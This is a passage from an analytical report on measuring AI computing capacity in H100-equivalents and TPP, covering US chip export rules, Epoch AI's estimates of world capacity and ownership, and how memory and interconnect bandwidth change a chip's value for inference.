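| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
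| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The allocation grew by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter for the rest of that year. Nine figures in a row are round numbers of H100s, so the officials who wrote the rule almost certainly chose the figures in H100s and then multiplied by the chip's TPP.

These limits never took practical effect. Exporters were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. This left the rule in an odd legal position for eighteen months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

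The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the Diffusion rule's allocations on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts of the rule, including an exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips.

### The 2026 rule on H200-class chips

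According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell the H200 in China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider applications for certain chips case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

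A chip qualifies only if it is below both of these ceilings:

- a TPP of 21,000, which is 1.33 H100-equivalents
- a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB per second

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, so it passes easily. AMD's MI325X probably explains the exact thresholds. It has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X, which puts its TPP at 20,920, just 80 below the ceiling, and its bandwidth is 6,000 GB per second. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is far above the ceiling. BIS seems to have set these thresholds to fit two existing chips, the H200 and the MI325X, whereas in 2022 and 2023 NVIDIA had designed chips to comply with thresholds already in place.

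The memory bandwidth limit applies separately, so a chip with slow arithmetic and very fast memory wouldn't qualify. BIS counts all the bandwidth between the chip and its working memory, wherever the memory sits, unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect. A designer therefore can't get under the limit by moving memory outside the package. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule doesn't limit them.

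The volume cap limits the total TPP of each product sent to China and Macau to half the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale. If US customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. BIS defines a product by its specifications, so every chip counted for a given product has the same TPP, and the cap is in effect a limit on the number of chips. The introduction to the rule describes the cap as half of the "total product shipped".

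This limit is much looser than a fixed allocation. In the example, China's 500,000 H200s would be about ten times what the Diffusion rule would have allowed India or Brazil without validated companies or special assurances. The cap also rises with every chip an American customer buys.

The cap on exports to China at half of a chip's American sales does, however, prevent a repeat of the H20, because a chip made only for China has no American sales. The introduction to the rule also limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. NVIDIA could still design a new chip below the thresholds in 3A090, but it couldn't use this policy to sell a new chip with a TPP of 20,999.

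BIS no longer relies only on the manufacturer's data sheet. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP, memory and interconnect figures, though it may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the sale. An inspectorate that measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents could copy this requirement, since false specifications would make its conversions wrong.

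### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import B300s can rent them in another country. The November 2026 rule addresses this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

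12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 H100-equivalents

The limit applies to the computing power those customers can use, so a data centre of any size can serve them up to that amount. An operator that later exceeds the limit also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

BIS counts linked data centres together, defining them as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Unlike the draft agreement's test of 25 Gbit/s, this definition has no minimum connection speed. That makes the rule harder to evade by using a slower connection, but companies with several sites will find it harder to know whether it applies to them. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and the aggregation method before the consultation closes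 in January 2027.

The table shows the largest number of chips that each of three of these limits would allow, using each chip's highest TPP. Two of the limits come from the rescinded Diffusion rule.

| Chip | TPP | Rental limit (12 million) | Small-order exception (26.9 million) | Country allocation (790 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 5,388 | 158,253 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 1,699 | 49,898 |
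| B300, rack version | 60,000 | 200 | 448 | 13,166 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 192 | 5,642 |

BIS doesn't have to revise a cap on total processing performance when a faster chip comes out, because the number of chips the cap permits falls automatically. Many users would think it falls too far for the B300. Two hundred B300s count as 758 H100-equivalents because of their 4-bit speed, but a customer who trains in FP8 gets the capacity of only about 505.

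### Which unit makes better law

TPP has clear advantages as a legal unit. It doesn't depend on any company's product, so BIS doesn't have to specify an H100 version or data sheet edition. The export rules cover how to calculate it for sparsity, chips with several number formats and designs with several processing units. Exporters have had years to learn these rules, and a court could apply them without having to define "equivalent".

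Almost nobody can judge the size of a TPP figure by looking at it. The Diffusion rule required certain large buyers in partner countries to file a certificate once they had received 253,000,000 TPP, while the draft agreement limits an unmonitored cluster to 253,184 TPP. A reader might confuse the two figures, but the first equals about 16,000 H100s and the second equals 16. A misplaced digit in a bill would also be much easier to notice if the limit were written in H100s.

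The H100-equivalent is easier to picture than TPP but less precisely defined. A legislator can ask how many companies own 1,000 H100s, what the chips cost and how long they would take to train a model. Officials also seem to find chips easier to think about, judging by the round numbers behind the Diffusion rule's allocations. In January 2026 BIS summarised its policy as covering "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", while the binding text uses only TPP and memory bandwidth. But "equivalent" has no legal meaning until somebody states the conversion, and people who use the H100-equivalent have stated it in several ways.

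A treaty or statute could define one H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,824, adopt the BIS rule that the highest dense TPP in any format counts, and state its limits in H100-equivalents. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would then be as exact as one of 253,184 TPP, and easier to understand.

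## Estimating the world's AI capacity in H100-equivalents

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have sold, so public figures for the world's AI capacity are estimates. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed ones. It estimates the number of chips from the revenue that companies report, then converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit processing rate by the H100's.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

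NVIDIA is the largest seller and discloses the most, so it makes the best example. Every quarter it reports revenue from "compute", mostly AI chips and servers, separately from revenue from networking equipment. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 and $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

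The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. NVIDIA doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives give hints when they present results to investors. In early 2025, for instance, they said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of the quarter's compute revenue.

Prices involve more guesswork. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the server's cost. Epoch AI uses a range for each chip model and year, such as $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023. Dividing a model's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by the conversion ratio gives the capacity in H100-equivalents.

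The table shows these steps for the third quarter of 2025, using estimates Epoch AI produced in January 2026. The revenue column is the number of chips times a typical price, so it won't match NVIDIA's accounts exactly.

| Chip | Revenue | Typical price | Chips | Conversion ratio | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
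| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

For the B300, the calculation is

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.37 million H100-equivalents

The H100 and H200 made up an eighth of NVIDIA's chips that quarter but only 5% of the capacity.

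Estimates for other companies use different methods. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue but not how much of it comes from Google. Epoch AI estimates Google's share, then estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of silicon, memory and packaging. This gives about $12,000 for a TPU v7. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, at which the same spending would have bought 50% more chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. Bernstein expected 700,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

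### How accurate the estimates are

Outsiders have had one good chance to check their estimates of NVIDIA's chip shipments against the company's own figures. Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips, leaving the model's total of 6.84 million only 2% below NVIDIA's 7 million. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents because each missing Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s. If every Blackwell had the rack version's rating, the model's total would be 10.7 million H100-equivalents and NVIDIA's 11.6 million, a shortfall of 7%.

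The Hopper result is also weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because Epoch AI took the same disclosure into account when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. Blackwell is a fairer test, and the model's estimate for it was 15% too low. Epoch AI suggests that it may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was less accurate. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and it wrote in a data note that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, and the correction lowered Epoch AI's estimate by about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had good evidence from satellite images and company statements of roughly a million chips at two large sites, but it had to guess what share of Amazon's chips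 those sites held.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for one chip model in one quarter usually spans a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The intervals for NVIDIA chips are narrower. The B300 interval in the table is 461,000 to 638,000 chips, while the TPU v7 interval for the same quarter is 24,000 to 78,000. Adding up many estimates reduces the relative error only if the errors are independent, and a wrong assumption about prices could push a whole series in the same direction.

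A second check is based on the supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the institute calculates the memory, packaging and silicon needed to make the chips in its estimate, then compares the result with estimates of what suppliers produced. This could expose a large overcount, because the supply of memory limits how many chips can be sold.

### The total and how fast it grows

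Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its first total, published in January 2026, was more than 15 million, but it used NVIDIA's results only up to October. The number of chips sold by late 2025 was also about 20 million, which makes the two figures easy to confuse. They are close by coincidence, because powerful Blackwells offset a large number of weaker TPUs, A100s and Trainiums, making the average chip worth about one H100.

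The total is now a year old, and the current one must be far higher. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything sold through 2025. Epoch AI also reported in November that 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grows 2.5-fold to 3-fold in 2026, it will reach 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, though this extrapolation could easily be wrong by several million.

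Two published growth rates, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold a year, both describe the capacity sold each quarter, not the total stock. Epoch AI introduces the 3.3 as growth in "total available computing capacity", but its analysis fits the trend to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer figure of 2.5 covers only sales since 2024. The 3.3 is higher because it includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and Epoch AI found roughly sixfold growth.

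2.5 is the better starting point for a forecast. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may just reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Each Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents by the 8-bit rate, so the next figures could jump even if NVIDIA sells no more chips than before.

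The stock does grow at a different rate from sales, at least for a while. A simplified example with invented quantities, but with Epoch AI's growth rates, shows why:

| Year | Capacity sold | Growth in sales | Total stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |

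After a surge in sales, old hardware makes up little of the total, so the stock grows faster than sales until the two rates converge. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. Epoch AI also reports that the stock of NVIDIA chips alone grew about 2.3-fold a year, based on an older series that goes back to 2019.

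### Sold, installed, owned and used

A chip that NVIDIA has sold may still be in a warehouse or waiting for a building to get power. Epoch AI's sales data count every delivered chip, including those not yet running and those no longer in use. Epoch AI estimates how much capacity was running at the end of 2025 by counting only chips sold at least one or two quarters earlier. A one-quarter delay gives about 16 million H100-equivalents, and a two-quarter delay gives about 12 million. By these estimates, between a fifth and two fifths of the capacity sold wasn't running yet.

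The length of the delay is uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But NVIDIA may record a sale before a company like CoreWeave receives the chips, for example when NVIDIA sells them to a server manufacturer.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total.

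The companies that develop the leading models often own very little. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get part of what their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
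| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the capacity in operation if that capacity was 16 million, or about half if it was 12 million. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap too much to show which had more.

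Epoch AI estimated from electricity use that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at that time, and Epoch AI divided this among the NVIDIA chips on sale in the preceding years. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the result depends on how many of each OpenAI had. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. For 2024 the two methods were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis because its main source is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

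Epoch AI publishes a separate dataset for each of these questions, and they are easy to mix up:

| Dataset | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Sales | Delivered chips, running or not | 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
| Frontier Data Centers | Chips running at large sites that Epoch AI has identified | 5.2 million by March 2026 |
| AI Chip Owners | Chips by owner, wherever they are and whoever rents them | Five US companies own over 70% |
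| AI Chip Users | Capacity that five developers use | About 6.1 million at the end of 2025 |
| AI Chip Imports | Chips by country, from customs and production data | 72% in the United States and about 10% in China since 2022 |

The differences between where chips are, who owns them and who uses them would matter for a treaty. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. No chip moved or changed owner, so a register of locations and owners would have shown no change, even though control over what the chips compute had passed to Anthropic.

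### Individual data centres

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of most sites from their power. Satellite images show the cooling equipment, which indicates how much heat the building can remove and therefore how much electricity its chips can use. Permits and company statements provide further evidence. Epoch AI then divides the power by what the chips likely to be installed there consume to get the capacity.

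Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a data centre in Inner Mongolia. In a satellite image, blurred colours on the first building's cooling fans showed that they were turning, so analysts judged that the building was operating by June 2025. Two more buildings were running by August 2026, which brought the site to 170 megawatts and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. That November, Epoch AI reported an estimate that this was 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

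Estimating a site's capacity from its power use requires knowing the type of chip. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent because its Huawei Ascend chips are less efficient than OpenAI's NVIDIA chips, which average about 1,100. Someone who knew only Horinger's power use and assumed NVIDIA chips would have estimated about 155,000 H100-equivalents, nearly double the figure for Ascend chips.

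For sites that have never held the size record, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate 80% of the time. If that applies to Horinger, the site probably has between 54,000 and 122,000 H100-equivalents, or 5–11% of Colossus 2. This compares only two sites, though, and Horinger isn't the largest in China. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

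The capacity of the largest single site has also grown about 3.3-fold a year, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. The match with the older growth rate for sales is another coincidence. The trend is based on only ten past observations, and when Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

Together, the sites Epoch AI has identified account for 26% of the capacity it believes was running in March 2026. (Koopmanschap and Barten cited a lower share, 15%.) The remaining 15 million H100-equivalents aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites.

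### The earlier count of AI supercomputers

Before Epoch AI began estimating sales, the main public count was the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems from company announcements, web searches and the Top500 list of supercomputers, to which owners submit their machines voluntarily. They estimated that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025.

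"Trends in AI Supercomputers" found that the performance of leading systems, measured in 16-bit operations per second, grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. About half of this growth came from more chips and half from faster chips. The rate matches Epoch AI's newer figure for sales, but the two measure different things, in different number formats and over different years. The choice of format will matter more in future, since Rubin chips gain far more speed at 8 bits than at 16.

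Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs 989 trillion per second, so the machine would equal about 20 million H100s, as much capacity as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. It would need 9 gigawatts of power, which the researchers considered the hardest requirement to meet.

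Low coverage is less of a problem for estimating growth rates than for estimating shares. A dataset built from announcements overrepresents owners who announce more. Google discloses little about its TPUs, so the dataset undercounts them, and some Chinese owners may have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues still think the overall distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters to compare countries, is more cautious and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

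The dataset also leaves out small systems, because a system needed at least 1% of the leading one's performance to be included. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 H100-class chips, so the cut-off was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. That is 125 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

### What governments can do with the totals

National shares are probably the most useful result of this work. Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. The import data put about 10% in China. The 15% figure, from Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer dataset, is the oldest and covers only the systems they found. The United States is far ahead in all three estimates, with roughly three quarters of capacity in both the import data and the supercomputer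 dataset.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding this range to the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies owned openly gives China between 6% and 13% of the world's capacity. Even at the highest figure, China would have far less capacity than the United States, but the median would increase China's own capacity by two thirds. An agreement that relied on declared stocks would therefore seriously undercount China's capacity.

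Totals also help analysts judge the size of a proposed export. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s are three million H100-equivalents, about three times what Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. Even if the estimate of that stock were off by 30%, the sale would still far exceed it.

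None of these estimates is nearly precise enough to support a limit on small clusters. A 5% error in the total of 20.2 million would be about a million H100-equivalents, enough for 63,000 clusters of 16, the draft agreement's limit. The gap between Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate and NVIDIA's disclosure is 460,000 chips, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would fill more than 72,000 such clusters. A thousand H100s, enough to break the draft's training ban within two weeks, are only about one twenty-thousandth of the total.

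If an inspectorate subtracted the declared chips from the estimated world total, much of the difference would be estimation error, chips awaiting installation and chips that no longer work, so it couldn't treat the whole difference as hidden chips. A shortfall of hundreds of thousands of chips might justify an investigation. Requiring manufacturers to report their exact sales would remove most of the estimation error, since NVIDIA knows how many chips it has shipped. To find sixteen missing chips, inspectors would still have to trace individual chips by serial number from the factory to a declared building.

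## What the unit leaves out: memory, bandwidth and networking

The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed, not its other specifications. Scher and colleagues justify this by saying that operations per second matter more than a chip's other properties, including its high-bandwidth memory. This is well supported for training, which is mainly what their draft agreement limits, but much less so for inference, where speed often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips.

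Some forecasters who count in H100-equivalents use a different measure for inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware part of a scenario about AI progress, describes TPP as most relevant to training but also "a strong proxy" for inference. However, it uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents companies could run.

### Why inference waits for memory

Before a chip can multiply anything by a weight, it has to fetch the weight from memory. It can fetch some weights while calculating with others, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two activities. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) writes this as

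time = max(arithmetic time, data-movement time)

Take a model with 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format. It fills 70 GB, so it just fits on one H100. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 70 GB:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 20.9 milliseconds

The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total:

140 × 10⁹ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) = 0.07 milliseconds

Reading the weights takes about 295 times as long as computing with them. The user gets at most 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would count as 2 H100-equivalents, but this user would still get at most 48 tokens per second.

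Training avoids the problem because the text already exists, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. With 10,000 tokens at a time, reading the weights still takes 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for running the model forward takes 707 milliseconds, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. The same is true of prefill, when the chip processes the user's input. During decode, the chip has to produce the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before.

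Companies make decode more efficient by serving many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so in principle serving a few hundred users takes hardly longer than serving one. But each conversation also needs its own cache of intermediate results (the "KV cache"), which saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. These caches take up memory, and the chip has to read every user's cache at each step.

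Epoch AI worked this out for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 rack with 72 chips. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For B users at once, the times at peak speed are

arithmetic, both stages: 1.5 × B milliseconds

data movement, both stages: about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Almost all of the 869 is the time needed to read 500 GB of weights a thousand times. The calculation assumes that the server processes one group's input while it produces another group's answers, a common technique that keeps both the memory and the arithmetic units busy. Under that assumption, arithmetic takes longer than data movement once there are more than about 870 users per rack, or 12 per chip, and faster memory wouldn't help beyond that point.

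Arithmetic speed can limit inference as well as training. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic replaces bandwidth as the limit at only 130 users, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones and the arithmetic for this grows with the square of the input length. A busy rack that processes a lot of new text therefore depends on arithmetic speed, so the H100-equivalent is a reasonable measure for that kind of inference.

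For AI agents, most of the work is often decode, with large caches to read. An agent returns to the same long conversation each time it uses a tool, and if the server has kept the cache, there is little new input to process. The ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and to memory size vary substantially between uses such as chatting and operating a computer (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026), so no single ratio could represent them all.

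Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to generate many attempts at a task before the developer's software adjusts its weights. The draft agreement's limit on post-training covers this work, so memory matters even to a rule that is only about training.

### The H200 and the H20

NVIDIA's H200 and H20 are good tests of the unit because they share the H100's basic design. Both have more and faster memory than the H100, and the H20 also has much slower arithmetic.

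The table applies the calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model to all three. The last two rows describe a server with eight identical chips, assuming that each conversation's cache takes up 1 GB and the operator fills the memory with conversations. All speeds are theoretical peaks.

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB | 96 GB |
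| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Time to process 8,000 tokens of input | 0.57 seconds | 0.57 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Output for one user on one chip | 48 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Output per chip in a full server | 2,980 tokens/s | 4,500 tokens/s | 2,110 tokens/s |
| The same, relative to the H100 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The H200 is 43% faster than the H100 for a single user, which exactly matches its increase in memory bandwidth. In a full server the advantage is slightly larger, because the H200's extra memory holds more conversations and so lets the chips use each weight for more of them.

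Published figures for the H200's advantage over the H100 vary. Alpha One Index's *AI Inference Benchmark Index*, a secondary collection of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, lists eight H200s at 118.5 samples per second on the language model Llama 2 70B and eight H100s at 84.2, a 41% advantage for the H200. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites guidance from Amazon's cloud business that rates the H200 at 3.8 times a small NVIDIA chip and the H100 at 3.5 times, which makes the H200 only 9% faster. Counting an H200 as exactly one H100-equivalent understates it for both workloads, and no other fixed number would be right for both.

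The same MLPerf list offers some support for the H100-equivalent. Measured by samples per second, an A100 is equivalent to 0.38 H100s and a B200 to about 2.5. The figures based on rated 16-bit arithmetic are 0.32 and 2.3. The conversion works reasonably well on this test when a chip's memory and arithmetic have improved together. The B200, for example, has 8 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.4 times the H100's, and 2.3 times its rated arithmetic.

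The conversion fails badly for the H20. The chip takes nearly seven times as long as an H100 to process the input, as its rating of 0.15 H100-equivalents would suggest, and it would be just as slow at ordinary training. But for a single user it produces the answer 19% faster than an H100. In the full server, it runs short of arithmetic speed before bandwidth, yet still achieves 0.7 of the H100's output. A million H20s would count as 150,000 H100-equivalents, but in this example they could produce as many tokens as about 700,000 H100s.

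An operator can further reduce the effect of the H20's weakness by using separate chips for the two stages. Some inference systems already use one pool of chips to process the input and another to generate the answers. H20s in the second pool would mostly do the work they are good at. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, a real strength that the chip's TPP doesn't measure.

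These figures are calculated from specifications, and a real H20, like the other chips, would run slower than its peak. They are most useful for showing how much a chip's H100-equivalent value depends on the job. The same chip can be worth 0.15, 0.7 or 1.2 H100s, and better data would not remove that difference.

### The same chips with different links

A chip's value for inference also depends on which other chips it can exchange data with quickly. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing, cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which a B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. The rack version's output was 4.4 times as high, although its arithmetic rating is only 11% higher.

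Much of the benefit arises because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and different tokens need different parts. If an operator spreads the weights across 72 chips, each chip stores and reads a small share and has more memory left for caches. But tokens must then travel between chips at every layer, so this works well only with very fast links. In a group of eight-chip servers, much of the traffic would cross a slower network.

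Headline figures for racks can also exaggerate the gain per chip. AIwire (2025) reported that a GB200 rack achieved up to 30 times the throughput of an eight-chip H200 system on the language model Llama 3.1 405B. The rack had nine times as many chips, so throughput per chip was up to about 3.3 times as high. Each GB200 chip is rated at 2.5 times the H200's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the links, memory, 4-bit arithmetic and software together added only about a third. A rack's advantage seems to depend heavily on the model and on how fast users expect answers.

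Slow links also delay training, but the losses within one server can be small. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server in Shanghai with eight H100s achieved 87% of ideal scaling in tests when the chips exchanged 64 MB of data and 93% when they exchanged 2 GB. Efficient scaling is harder with thousands of chips spread across many servers.

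The draft agreement counts each chip in a cluster at the same value regardless of how fast its links are. This is cautious for clusters with slow links, because their chips still count in full. It is less cautious for a tightly linked rack, whose inference capacity can be several times the sum of its H100-equivalents.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI, which publishes most of the estimates in H100-equivalents, introduced a separate measure for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) describes this measure, the Inference Performance Index, which combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. The Index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle. Its unit is the GB300-equivalent, the modelled capacity of one chip in NVIDIA's GB300 rack.

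Nexithon Technologies gives some of the results. For the agentic work in the model, a GB300 chip has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. It has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 on an eight-chip board, even though the two chips have nearly the same silicon. The table compares the two measures, with Index values scaled so that the H100 equals 1.

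| Chip | H100-equivalents, 8-bit rate | Inference Performance Index, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| B300, eight-chip board | 2.3 | about 13 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 2.5 | about 25 |

No single specification of the GB300 is close to 25 times the H100's, so the estimate of 25 needs an explanation. The GB300 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory. A rule based on bandwidth instead of arithmetic would therefore also miss most of the difference.

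The size of the model is probably a large part of the answer. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and Epoch AI's figures imply that a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs a cache of about 4.5 GB. Compare eight H100s with eight B300s, using the rack version's 288 GB and 8 TB/s per chip:

| | Eight H100s | Eight B300s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bandwidth | 26.8 TB/s | 64 TB/s | 2.4 |
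| Total memory | 640 GB | 2,300 GB | 3.6 |
| Memory left after the weights | 140 GB | 1,800 GB | 13 |
| Long conversations at once | 31 | about 400 | 13 |
| Peak output during decode | 1,300 tokens/s | 11,200 tokens/s | 8.6 |

The weights nearly fill the H100s' memory, so each read of the weights can serve only a few users. The B300s have 3.6 times as much memory but room for 13 times as many conversations, and they produce over eight times as many tokens. Faster links add to the advantage. This example isn't the Index's own calculation, and it leaves out the input stage. An operator could spread the model over more H100s, which would free up memory but put more traffic on the links. Still, the example shows how modest improvements in several specifications can multiply into a very large one when the model barely fits on the older chips. The advantage would shrink for a smaller model.

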